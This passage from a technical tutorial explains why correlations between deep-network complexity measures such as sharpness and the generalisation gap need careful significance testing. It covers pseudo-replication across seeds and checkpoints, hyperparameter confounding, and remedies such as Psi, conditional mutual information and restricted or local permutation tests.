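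A scatter plot shows clumps, curves and outliers that an interval would hide, and publishing every point is better than publishing a coefficient alone. But the spread of the points doesn't by itself show how uncertain the correlation is. The spread determines how high tau is. The uncertainty is how much tau would change if someone drew another set of runs, and it also depends on the number of independent points. Twelve networks and 540 networks can be scattered equally widely around the same trend and both give a tau of 0.68. By the Fisher method, the interval is 0.35 to 0.86 for twelve networks and 0.65 to 0.71 for 540 independent networks.

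The 540 networks cover only 27 configurations, which combine three architectures, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration 20 times, using four seeds and, for each seed, five random subsets of the training images. They computed the correlations only on networks with a training accuracy above 85 per cent, so there may be fewer than 540 points. If the repeated runs added no information beyond their configuration, the effective number of points would be 27 and the interval would be 0.51 to 0.80. The right interval lies somewhere between the two calculations, and both are consistent with a strong positive association.

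The comparison with the rival quantities is harder to judge. On the gap in loss, the regret had a tau of 0.680 and the best rival had 0.643. Even on the most generous count, which treats both as estimates from 540 independent networks, the difference has a p-value of about 0.10, so this column does not separate them. On the gap in error, the regret had a tau of 0.687 and the best rival had 0.544. That difference is far beyond chance for 540 independent networks, but for 27 its p-value is about 0.23. These calculations treat the two studies as separate samples. Because both studies used the same configurations and subsets of images, their errors are probably correlated, and a test that compared the measures network by network could be more sensitive. That test would need both measures on the same trained networks, so it cannot be done from the published coefficients alone.

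The 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 have a similar structure, with 33 configurations each run three times. Yang and colleagues report Pearson correlations of about 0.9 or higher for them. For a correlation of 0.90, the interval is 0.85 to 0.93 with 99 independent networks and 0.81 to 0.95 with 33. Three of the networks barely learned, with training accuracies below 25 per cent, and lie far from the others at the low end of both the regret and the gap. Yang and colleagues note that their theory does not apply to these three. Outliers that lie along the trend raise Pearson's r disproportionately, but these three appear in only 291 of the 4,851 pairs used to compute Kendall's tau.

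## When do training runs not count as independent observations?

The exact p-value for Kendall's tau assumes that every order of the gaps is equally likely when the measure has no association with them. This is correct if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the joint probability distribution of their values. Runs set up and trained independently in the same way are exchangeable. So are runs that all depend on one another to the same degree (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). Runs are not exchangeable when some of them resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

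The p-value for Kendall's tau is valid if either the complexity measure or the generalisation gap is exchangeable across runs. For example, if sharpness is independent of the gap and its values are exchangeable, every matching of sharpness values to gaps is equally likely, even if the gaps cluster. The p-value becomes unreliable when the same runs resemble each other in both the measure and the gap. This is common, because whatever makes two runs similar usually affects both.

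Counting such runs as independent observations is pseudo-replication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, found it in 27 per cent of 176 experimental studies. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and calculates a standard error as if there had been a million experiments. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) compares classification scores under two settings of a penalty. The differences are significant if 90 pairs of scores are counted as independent, but that count is about ten times the real sample size, partly because it includes two readings of each trained run. The differences are not significant when the calculation uses the smaller number of independent cells.

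### Six configurations with ten seeds each

Suppose a researcher trains six configurations with ten seeds each. The runs of one configuration share every hyperparameter, so their sharpness and generalisation gaps tend to be similar. If all 60 runs were independent, a tau of about 0.17 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but if the observations are the six configuration means, tau must be at least 0.87.

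The 60 runs form 1,770 pairs. Of these, 270 compare two seeds of the same configuration and 1,500 compare runs of different configurations. When the seeds of each configuration lie close together and the configurations lie far apart, all 100 pairs of runs from any two configurations point the same way, so the test counts one comparison a hundred times. The table assumes this separation, and also assumes that the 270 pairs within configurations are half concordant and half discordant:

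| Discordant pairs of configurations, out of 15 | Tau of the six means | p-value from 6 observations | Tau of the 60 runs | p-value from 60 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 0.62 | below 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.000008 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.0014 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.056 |

The measure orders ten of the 15 pairs of configurations correctly, and the other five are discordant. A measure unrelated to generalisation would give a result at least this far from chance 47 per cent of the time, so the p-value is 0.47. Treating the 60 runs as independent observations instead gives a p-value of 0.0014.

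With 60 runs, a positive tau is significant if at most five pairs of configurations are discordant, so under these assumptions the false positive rate is also about 47 per cent. Adding seeds raises the rate, which reaches 100 per cent with a hundred seeds per configuration. Six configurations form 15 pairs, which cannot split evenly into concordant and discordant, so tau is never exactly zero, and with 600 runs even the smallest possible departure from zero is significant.

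In real experiments the configurations overlap, and the damage is smaller. For Pearson's correlation, having m seeds per configuration multiplies the variance by roughly

1 + (m − 1) × (share of the measure's variance that lies between configurations) × (the same share for the gap)

and this is a reasonable guide for rank correlations too. If the shares are 0.9 for sharpness and 0.5 for the gap, ten seeds give a factor of 5.05, and the 60 runs are worth about 12 independent ones. If either share is zero, the factor is 1 and the ordinary p-value is correct.

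### Which count fits which question

The number of independent observations depends on the question. If the question is whether sharpness ranks configurations by their generalisation gap, there are six observations, and extra seeds only make the six means more precise. If the question is whether the sharper of two networks with the same hyperparameters has the larger gap, each configuration supplies ten observations. The test statistic is then the average of the six within-configuration taus, which is significant once it reaches about 0.20.

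Pooling can also make the p-value too large. Suppose a measure perfectly ranks the ten seeds within each configuration but is unrelated to the differences between configurations. Only 15 per cent of all pairs are within a configuration, so tau over the 60 runs would be about 0.15, which is not significant.

Runs with different seeds are independent replicates when the question is whether two particular configurations differ in their average generalisation gap. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. If the treatment is a set of hyperparameters, that unit is a single run. But the researcher does not assign sharpness, which comes with the configuration, so ten seeds of each of two configurations give ten readings of one comparison between a sharper and a flatter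 configuration.

Biologists have debated the same question about animal experiments. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22 per cent replicated the correct unit, and 46 per cent had pseudo-replication. A reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, disputes one of their examples, in which each mouse receives two treatments twice. Counting all four measurements of a mouse as independent can raise the false positive rate if the researcher wants to generalise beyond that mouse. Likewise, ten runs of one configuration with different seeds can support a claim about that configuration but provide little evidence about others.

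### Checkpoints of one run

One run can supply hundreds of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), but each is trained from the one before, so neighbouring checkpoints have similar sharpness and similar generalisation gaps. Treating them as independent observations makes the p-value far too small. If the measure and the gap both rise steadily over ten saved epochs, tau is 1 and the p-value is below 0.000001, even if the two are unrelated.

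Unrelated series can appear correlated even without a steady trend. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that Kendall's tau between two independent random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, does not shrink towards zero as the walks get longer. Its standard deviation settles at about 0.33. With 2,000 points, any tau beyond 0.029 is significant under the usual test, so the test nearly always rejects independence, and the probability of rejection tends to 1 as the series grows. The exact test and the ordinary permutation test fail in the same way, because both compare tau with its distribution for independent observations. Training is not a random walk, and a quantity that fluctuates around a stable level causes less trouble, but saving checkpoints more often still adds much less information than their number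 suggests.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, correlated a complexity measure with training loss, using epochs as data points. The measure splits a network's weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and estimates the length of the shortest computer program that could produce them. They trained small networks with two-valued weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 200 networks at each of five sizes. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole networks, which avoids counting epochs as independent. The 95 per cent interval for Pearson's correlation was 0.72 to 0.81 for the smallest size and 0.91 to 0.91 for the largest.

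These figures concern the training loss, not the generalisation gap. In a control experiment, Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks of the middle size on random inputs with random labels, so there was nothing to generalise. Their measure still correlated with the training loss, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for networks of the same size on MNIST. A simpler measure, the entropy of the blocks, had an interval of 0.76 to 0.80 on the random data. They take the lower figure for their own measure as a sign that it responds to structure in the data. Part of the drop from MNIST may come from the training procedure, since the control networks ran for a fixed 15 epochs without early stopping. A complexity measure can follow the training loss closely in networks that are only memorising, so its correlation with the training loss is not evidence about generalisation.

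### Shared starting weights and fine-tuned copies

Researchers often reuse the same seeds, say 0 to 9, for every configuration. If the configurations share an architecture, all runs with seed 3 then start from identical weights, and if they also share a batch size, those runs usually see the training examples in the same order. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that trained language models keep a trace specific to their initialisation seed even when the data and their order are identical, so training does not necessarily erase the effect of the initial weights.

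Reusing seeds mostly helps when comparing configurations, because a lucky start benefits every configuration equally and cancels out. When comparing seeds, though, it makes the p-value too small. If seed 3 gives a flat network with a small generalisation gap in all six configurations, those six runs are closer to one observation than to six. If each configuration has only one run, all from the same seed, the shared start affects every run. Their order doesn't change if the start shifts them all by the same amount, but the result may not hold for other starting weights.

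Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network, creates a stronger dependence between networks that share an ancestor. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) uses sets of ten pretrained image models with 12 fine-tuned "children" each to test methods for tracing which model descends from which. A researcher who correlated a complexity measure with the generalisation gap on such a set would have 120 networks. A tau of 0.12 would be significant if all 120 were independent, but with only ten independent networks it would have to reach 0.51. In one of the experiments, the children were checkpoints from different fine-tuning epochs, which adds dependence between checkpoints to the dependence from a shared ancestor.

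Models that share starting weights remain detectably related even after long fine-tuning. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether two models began from independent random weights. They applied it to 21 language models with the same architecture, and it detected all 69 dependent pairs, including pairs with a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 per cent of the base model's original training budget. The test compares weights rather than generalisation gaps, but norms and sharpness are computed from the weights, so they can be similar too. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent whenever their starting weights are. That definition is too loose for testing complexity measures, because two seeds of one configuration meet it but share every hyperparameter.

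### A shared test set

Nearly every study measures the generalisation gaps of all its networks on the same test images. An unusually hard test set raises every gap, so the errors in the measured gaps are correlated. This alone does not invalidate the significance test, because a shift that is the same for every run does not change the order of the gaps, and errors that are equally correlated across all pairs of runs are still exchangeable.

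Sharing the test set also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two networks each have 5 per cent error on the same 10,000 images, and exactly one of them is right on 300 of those images. The difference between their errors then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if each network had its own 10,000 test images. Using different test sets can also make it unclear whether runs disagree because of their seeds or their test problems. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), which studies methods that train models on their own answers, one seed was tested on a full set of problems and two others on a sample of 175. For one method, the first seed gained more problems than it lost, and the other two lost more than they gained. The disagreement remained when the first seed was rescored on the same 175 problems, so it came from the seeds.

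Testing every network on the same images can make the p-value misleading when some networks make more similar mistakes than others. If wide networks tend to misclassify the same images, and the test set happens to include many of those images, all the wide networks get larger generalisation gaps together. They probably have similar sharpness too, so the p-value is too small as evidence about fresh images. Averaging over seeds does not remove this error because all the seeds are tested on the same images, so more test data or a different test set is needed.

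### Separate runs pooled across datasets

Each data point in *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) is a separate network, measured once after 200,000 training steps. The paper's complexity measure is a "soft rank" of the Hessian, calculated with a related matrix, the Fisher information, in place of the Hessian. The soft rank is the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues σ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue far above λ adds nearly 1 and one far below adds nearly 0, so the sum roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves strongly. The soft rank had a tau of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue.

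Shoham and colleagues report these taus without p-values or intervals, and they pool three architectures, three datasets and three training-set sizes. If they trained every combination of the settings they list, there were 1,701 networks, and two thirds of the pairs compared networks trained on different datasets. Even if the soft rank ordered all of those pairs correctly, the average tau within a dataset would have to be at least 0.52 to produce 0.84 overall, so the result cannot come only from telling the datasets apart. However, fewer than 4 per cent of the pairs would share an architecture, a dataset and a training-set size, and an overall tau of 0.84 is compatible with any tau among those pairs. There are only three observations for testing whether the correlation would hold on a new dataset, one for each dataset, however many networks were trained on it.

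### Averaging over seeds

The simplest remedy is to average the gap and the measure over the seeds in each configuration, then compute tau from those averages. Krishnamachari recommends this as the starting point for most student papers. Averaging ten seeds cuts the seed-to-seed noise in each gap by a factor of about three, so fewer pairs of configurations end up in the wrong order because of noise. The researcher has to choose how to average in advance, because the mean sharpness and the mean of its logarithm can put configurations in different orders.

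Averaging the runs within each configuration makes the p-value valid, but the test still has little power when there are few configurations. With six averages, significance at the two-sided 5% level requires a tau of at least 0.87, and with five it requires a perfect ranking.

### Restricted permutation

A restricted permutation test shuffles values only in ways that preserve the dependence between runs. It has two basic versions, which answer different questions. One tests the association between the complexity measure and the generalisation gap across seeds, by shuffling the gaps only within each configuration. With six configurations of ten runs each, there are (10!)⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁹, possible arrangements, so a computer draws a random sample of them. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 divided by the number of arrangements in the sample, including the observed one.

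To test the association between configurations, the researcher moves all ten gaps of a configuration together to another configuration. Six configurations allow only 6! = 720 arrangements and five allow only 120, however many seeds there are, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/720 or 1/120. The test's power is close to that of a test on the averages, because it still compares only six or five units.

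Moving whole configurations also requires the same number of runs in each. Discarding runs that never reach the required training loss can easily make the numbers unequal, and the researcher must then drop further runs or go back to averages. For more complicated designs, such as checkpoints within fine-tuned copies of several pretrained models, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, arrange the observations as a tree and allow swaps only between branches with the same size and structure. They warn that these restrictions can reduce power because they leave fewer possible arrangements.

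### Resampling whole configurations

The bootstrap estimates a 95 per cent confidence interval for tau by resampling the observed data with replacement thousands of times, recomputing tau each time, and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole configurations and keeps all the runs of each one it draws. *ClusterBootstrap*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, stresses that the resampling should mirror how the researcher collected the data. That is awkward for a hyperparameter grid, because the researcher chose the configurations instead of sampling them at random.

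Six configurations are too few for the bootstrap to work well. A resample of six contains only four different configurations on average, and all six appear in just 1.5 per cent of resamples. The worst case is a perfect ranking, because every resample of it is also perfectly ranked. With tau-b, which allows for the ties between repeated configurations, the interval for the averages then runs from 1 to 1, even though a measure whose true tau is well below 1 could easily rank six configurations perfectly. With tau-a, the repeated configurations count as ties and pull the estimate towards zero. If the configurations have unequal numbers of seeds, the result of each resample also depends on whether it happened to include configurations with many seeds or few. The simulations in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* left this problem for future work.

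### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model uses all 60 runs and describes the dependence explicitly. In its simplest form,

gap = intercept + slope × measure + configuration offset + noise

where the offsets are random draws from a normal distribution whose variance the model estimates. Runs of one configuration share an offset, so the model does not count them as independent. It estimates a slope and not tau, and it assumes a straight line unless the researcher first replaces the values by ranks.

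A single slope also mixes the association across configurations with the association across seeds within a configuration. The usual solution is to fit a separate slope for each, using two predictors: the configuration's average value of the measure and each run's deviation from that average. The slope across configurations is still estimated from six points.

The variance of the offsets is hard to estimate from a few groups. In the simulations of *Fixed or random?*, the estimate stabilised with five or more groups and was biased towards zero with fewer. If the model estimates the variance as exactly zero (which software reports as a singular fit), the offsets disappear and the model treats the 60 runs as independent again. Even so, the average false positive rate for the slope was not affected in those simulations. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* similarly reports that, with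 fewer than five groups, the slope estimates were fairly robust but the variance estimates were not. Five or six configurations are therefore about the fewest the method can handle. Giving each configuration its own fixed offset avoids estimating the variance, and *Fixed or random?* found this more conservative after a singular fit. However, the fixed offsets absorb every difference between configurations, leaving only the comparison between seeds.

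## Can a hyperparameter produce the correlation by itself?

Averaging over seeds corrects the number of observations, but hyperparameters can still produce a correlation across configurations. Suppose a higher learning rate makes networks flatter and also reduces their generalisation gaps through an unrelated mechanism. Sharpness and the gap then fall together as the learning rate rises, because the learning rate is a confounder, a common cause of both. Training more networks does not help, because the association is real and the p-value measures only how easily chance could produce it.

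In an invented example, nine runs are split evenly among three learning rates. The three groups do not overlap in sharpness or in generalisation gap, and they rank in the same order on both. The 27 pairs of runs with different learning rates are therefore all concordant. Of the nine pairs with the same learning rate, four are concordant and five discordant, which is no better than chance. Tau over all 36 pairs is (31 − 5)/36 = 0.72, with a p-value of 0.006, even though sharpness gives no information about the gap among runs with the same learning rate.

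Jiang and colleagues describe two explanations for a correlation between a complexity measure and the generalisation gap. Changing a hyperparameter may lower the measure, which then reduces the gap, or it may lower both separately, with the measure having no effect on the gap. An experiment that varies only the learning rate cannot distinguish the two explanations, because every systematic difference between its networks comes from the learning rate. Distinguishing them requires runs that share hyperparameter values but differ in the measure.

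### Seven hyperparameters with three values each

In 2019 Jiang and colleagues trained a grid of convolutional networks for this purpose. They used CIFAR-10 and three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (which switches off a random share of a network's units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. For instance, the depths were two, four and eight blocks of layers, and the batch sizes were 32, 64 and 128. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations. They repeated the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and ran it once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each network they computed more than 40 complexity measures.

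The most successful measure was a worst-case form of adaptive, or magnitude-aware, sharpness. It is the inverse of the largest perturbation, relative to the size of the weights, that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent. Its tau with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.484. Spectral complexity, which is built from singular values, had a strongly negative tau.

To show how misleading such figures can be, Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that depends only on depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. On their CIFAR-10 networks it would have a tau of 0.362. Two thirds of all pairs in the grid differ in depth, so this means that depth alone orders about 77 per cent of those pairs correctly. The path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, had a tau of 0.373, hardly more than depth alone. On SVHN, ordering the networks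 by depth gave a tau of 0.62, higher than the 0.57 for magnitude-aware sharpness.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

The granulated Kendall coefficient, Psi, compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose one hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, and one setting of the other six. This gives a group of three networks that differ only in learning rate. Compute tau for the group.
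2. Do the same for all 3⁶ = 729 settings of the other six, and average the 729 taus. The result is ψ for the learning rate.
3. Compute ψ for each of the seven hyperparameters and average them: Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇)/7.

The measure that depends only on depth does well on one axis of the grid and no better than chance on the other six. Depth has a ψ of about 0.9 on its own axis, so Psi should be about 0.9/7 = 0.13. Jiang and colleagues report 0.11, compared with the tau of 0.362. For the real measures, the table separates the depth axis from the other six:

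| Measure | Tau | ψ for depth | Average ψ for the other six | Psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.46 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.21 | 0.311 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | −0.553 | 0.27 | 0.154 |
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.03 | −0.154 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.36 | −0.434 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness has a positive ψ on every axis, so its tau does not come from depth alone. The Fisher–Rao norm has a positive ψ on six axes, but it mostly orders networks of different depths the wrong way round, which brings its overall tau close to zero. Parameter count has a ψ close to zero on every axis except depth.

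Two measures that combine the layers' spectral norms, labelled a product and a sum in the paper, show how much depth matters. Their ψ values are identical on six axes and opposite on depth, at −0.909 for the product and 0.909 for the sum. This difference moves tau from −0.559 for the product to 0.102 for the sum, although the two measures perform the same when comparing networks of equal depth.

Psi uses only pairs of networks that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, or 15,309 of the grid's 2.39 million pairs (0.64 per cent). It therefore does not directly test whether a complexity measure helps someone choose between two networks that differ in several ways at once.

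Psi removes the influence of the hyperparameters that stay fixed in each group, but not of the one that varies. On the learning-rate axis, for example, the learning rate can still affect both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues ranked the values of each hyperparameter in the order that practitioners expect, such as larger learning rates giving smaller gaps, and computed how well this order predicted the gap when only that hyperparameter varied. The ψ values were 0.969 for dropout, 0.909 for depth, 0.735 for weight decay, 0.733 for learning rate, 0.652 for batch size, 0.171 for width and −0.055 for optimiser. Suppose we add the seven ranks of each configuration to make a single number. This number reproduces the expected order on every axis, so its Psi is the average of the seven values, 0.59. That is higher than the 0.516 of the best real measure, although the number is computed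 from the hyperparameters alone, before any training.

A high Psi therefore shows that a measure responds to many hyperparameters in the same direction as the gap does, but not that the measure affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues called Psi "only a small step" towards capturing the causal relationship.

Later studies adopted Psi, with mixed results for individual measures. In *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 243 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying five hyperparameters that did not include dropout or the choice of optimiser. Magnitude-aware sharpness had a Psi of 0.481, close to the earlier figure. The Fisher–Rao norm had a Psi of 0.663 and a tau of 0.649, far above the 2019 values of 0.154 and 0.078, and its ψ for depth was 0.771, compared with −0.553 in 2019. The architecture was also different, so the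 choice of hyperparameters may not fully explain these differences.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, found that many sharpness measures still had a positive Psi on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set across three architectures. They trained every run for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a common training loss, so training loss could be another common cause of sharpness and generalisation.

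Cheng and colleagues question a different part of the 2019 result. Two of the 2019 measures combine sharpness with a norm in one formula. These measures had Psi values of 0.398 and 0.360, and removing the norm changed little. Cheng and colleagues argue that the fixed formula may have lost information, so they keep sharpness and the norm as two separate numbers. Their main comparisons hold the architecture and training procedure constant, which rules out depth and width as common causes. But the networks still differ in the hyperparameters that were swept, and these can drive sharpness, the norm and generalisation.

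### Testing an average of three-run taus

Each tau inside Psi uses only three runs, too few for any single group to be significant. A grid with more values per hyperparameter makes each group more informative. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) uses Psi on a grid of learning rates and batch sizes to check whether a hyperparameter drives both the complexity measure and generalisation. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated that experiment with six learning rates and six batch sizes, so each inner tau compares six runs, enough for a single group to reach significance.

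With three values per hyperparameter, any evidence must come from the average tau across groups, and a test of that average has to allow for the reuse of runs. In the 2019 grid, each run belongs to seven groups, one for each hyperparameter. If a run has both an unusually large gap and an unusually large value of the measure, it raises tau in all seven. The 5,103 groups are therefore not independent.

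The size of the effect follows from counting the groups that share a run. Suppose the measure and the gap of every run are independent random draws. The tau of one group has variance 11/27, and the taus of two groups with one run in common have covariance 4/81. For k hyperparameters with three values each, adding these up gives

variance of Ψ = (4k + 7) / (27 × k × 3ᵏ⁻¹)

Treating the groups as independent would replace 4k + 7 by 11.

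| Hyperparameters | Runs | Groups | Standard deviation of Psi if the groups were independent | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 243 | 405 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 5,103 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With 27 runs, Psi must reach about 0.32 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The threshold would be 0.24 if the test ignored the reuse of runs across groups. A permutation test accounts for this reuse if it shuffles the measure's values across runs and uses each run's new value in every group that contains it. Shuffling each group separately would give the same run different values in different groups, making the resulting distribution too narrow.

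A permutation test over the whole grid checks whether the measure is associated with the gap at all, and a common cause alone can produce an association. To test a single hyperparameter, the researcher can shuffle within its 729 groups, which share no runs. Under this shuffling, ψ has a standard deviation of 0.024, so any value beyond about 0.05 is significant. But a significant value may show only that the measure and the gap both respond to that hyperparameter.

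Repeating the grid with new seeds does not solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues report very small standard deviations across the five repeats of their 2019 study, but these measure how much Psi varies with the seed, not how much it would vary with a different choice of hyperparameter values. Nakai and colleagues note a similar limit in their bootstrap intervals for how well each measure selects a network, which do not model the dependence between sets that share architectures or trained runs.

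### Conditional mutual information

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information the measure's ordering gives about the gap's ordering once chosen hyperparameters are known. For a pair of runs, let V(μ) be +1 if the first run has the larger measure and −1 otherwise, and define V(g) in the same way for the gap. The mutual information between the two signs is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

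If nothing else is known about the runs, the result depends only on tau. With p = (1 + tau)/2, the fraction of pairs in the right order, the mutual information in bits is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a tau of 0.484 the formula gives 0.176, close to the 0.174 reported for magnitude-aware sharpness. Changing the sign of tau swaps p and 1 − p and leaves I unchanged, so spectral complexity, with a tau of −0.537, scores 0.219 and looks more informative than sharpness. Its ranking is informative if reversed, but the theory behind it predicts the opposite of the observed order. Readers need tau or Psi beside I to know the direction.

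The next step is conditioning on a set S of hyperparameters. For each combination of values that the two runs can have on S, one computes the mutual information among the pairs with those values. The average of these, divided by the uncertainty that remains about V(g), is a score between 0 and 1:

Î = I(V(μ); V(g) | S) / H(V(g) | S)

The conditional entropy H is the remaining uncertainty. Knowing the depths of both networks reduces H from 1 bit to 0.83. It also reduces spectral complexity's score from 0.219 to 0.081, so depth accounts for most of that measure's information about the gap. The score for magnitude-aware sharpness falls only from 0.174 to 0.142.

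The final score, K, is the smallest value of Î over all sets of at most two hyperparameters. A measure gets a high K only if no pair of hyperparameters can explain its association with the gap. Magnitude-aware sharpness has a K of 0.054, spectral complexity 0.036 and the Fisher–Rao norm 0.0013. Parameter count has a K of exactly zero because depth and width together determine it.

A random measure scored between 0.0001 and 0.0009. Its score is above zero because an estimate of mutual information from a finite sample cannot be negative, so chance fluctuations always raise it. The score is this small only because the grid is so large. For small tau, the mutual information I is about 0.72 × tau². With twelve runs and no true relationship, tau has a variance of 0.049, so a random measure would average about 0.035 even before any conditioning. A researcher with a dozen runs could not interpret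 a score of 0.05 as the 2019 study does.

Jiang and colleagues fix at most two hyperparameters at a time when calculating K, partly to save computation. A number calculated from three or more hyperparameters, such as the sum of ranks above, can keep a positive K because the others are still free to vary. K also has no p-value, and the random baseline is a weak substitute for one. The relevant comparison is with a measure that depends on the hyperparameters and has no further connection to the gap, whereas the baseline shows how a measure unrelated to everything would score.

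Interpreting K as evidence of causation also requires the assumption, stated by Jiang and colleagues, that hyperparameters affect generalisation only by changing some complexity measure. If dropout reduces the gap in a way that no measure in the study captures, it can still make a measure correlate with the gap.

### Partial correlation

With few runs, a researcher may prefer to subtract the effect of a hyperparameter from both quantities and correlate what remains. Tan and colleagues define the partial correlation of X and Y given Z in this way. Regress X on Z and keep the residuals, which are the parts of X that the regression does not predict. Do the same for Y, then correlate the two sets of residuals. For Pearson's r and a single Z, the result is

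r(XY given Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)]

Suppose the learning rate has a correlation of −0.8 with sharpness and −0.7 with the generalisation gap. The learning rate alone would then produce a correlation of 0.56 between sharpness and the gap. If the observed correlation is 0.56, the partial correlation is zero, and if it is 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.43 = 0.33. Replacing the values with ranks gives a partial version of Spearman's rho. Tan and colleagues compute this and a partial Kendall's tau for networks with the same batch size, conditioning on the learning rate. They also use a permutation test to test the hypothesis that the partial correlation is zero.

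Partial correlation uses every run and needs no grid, but it removes only the part of the hyperparameters' effect that the regression captures. Suppose the middle one of three evenly spaced learning rates gives the lowest sharpness and the smallest gap, while the lowest and highest give equally bad results. A straight line through these points is flat, so the regression subtracts nothing, and the partial correlation can be close to 1 even though the learning rate explains all the variation in both sharpness and gap. Subtracting the average of the runs at each learning rate avoids this. With several hyperparameters there may also be interactions, such as a learning rate that is harmful only with small batches, and subtracting one average per learning rate and one per batch size does not remove them.

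### Shuffling within groups

When several runs share each value of a hyperparameter, a local permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of that hyperparameter's effect. It works like the restricted permutation test of the previous section, but groups runs by the value of a conditioning variable, such as the learning rate, instead of by configuration. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) study this test for any statistic computed from the groups, such as the average tau within them.

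The null hypothesis is that the measure and the gap are independent among runs with the same value of the conditioning variable. If the learning rate is the only common cause and each learning rate forms a group, every shuffle is as likely as the real data, so the test is valid whichever statistic it uses.

The test also gives a p-value, which K does not. Tan and colleagues use conditional mutual information as the statistic and shuffle among runs that share a batch size and a learning rate. Their experiments on house prices and handwritten digits had ten seeds per configuration, so each group contained ten runs. Their CIFAR-10 grid had one seed per configuration, which left nothing to shuffle, so they report the test only for the other two datasets.

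Tests that condition on a hyperparameter generally need runs that share a value of it. Kim, Neykov and colleagues proved that if a test is valid for every discrete conditioning variable, its chance of detecting a real association is hardly greater than its false positive rate when values of that variable rarely repeat. This matters for researchers who draw learning rates at random from a continuous range, because no two of their runs share a learning rate.

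They must group similar learning rates instead. Wide groups still contain different learning rates, which can act as a common cause, while narrow groups contain too few runs to shuffle. Training more networks can make the problem with wide groups worse, because a test on more runs can detect a smaller leftover effect. The bound that Kim, Neykov and colleagues derive for the excess false positive rate grows with the square root of the number of runs, so larger studies need narrower groups.

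Recent work suggests that very small groups can be enough. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a later paper also titled *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the researcher choose the groups after seeing the conditioning variable but before seeing the measure or the gap. For example, the researcher can sort 30 runs by learning rate, pair neighbours, and count how many of the 15 pairs agree, meaning that the run with the larger measure also has the larger gap. If the learning rate is the only common cause and the paired rates are close, each pair has roughly a 50% chance of agreeing. Twelve agreeing pairs give a one-sided p-value of 0.018, while 11 give 0.059. Chen and colleagues show that using groups of two reduces power by at most a constant factor if the distributions of the measure and the gap change smoothly with the conditioning variable.

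Pairing works less well when there are many hyperparameters, because two runs with similar learning rates may still differ in depth, width and other settings. Any unmatched hyperparameter that differs within a pair can still produce the correlation.

### Why conditioning on everything leaves only the seeds

It seems natural to solve the problem by conditioning on every hyperparameter at once. In the 2019 grid, the number of runs available for comparison shrinks with each one:

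| Hyperparameters held fixed | Groups | Runs in each group | What still varies within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,187 | all seven, and the seed |
| 1 | 3 | 729 | six, and the seed |
| 2 | 9 | 243 | five, and the seed |
| 6 | 729 | 3 | one, and the seed |
| 7 | 2,187 | 1 | nothing |

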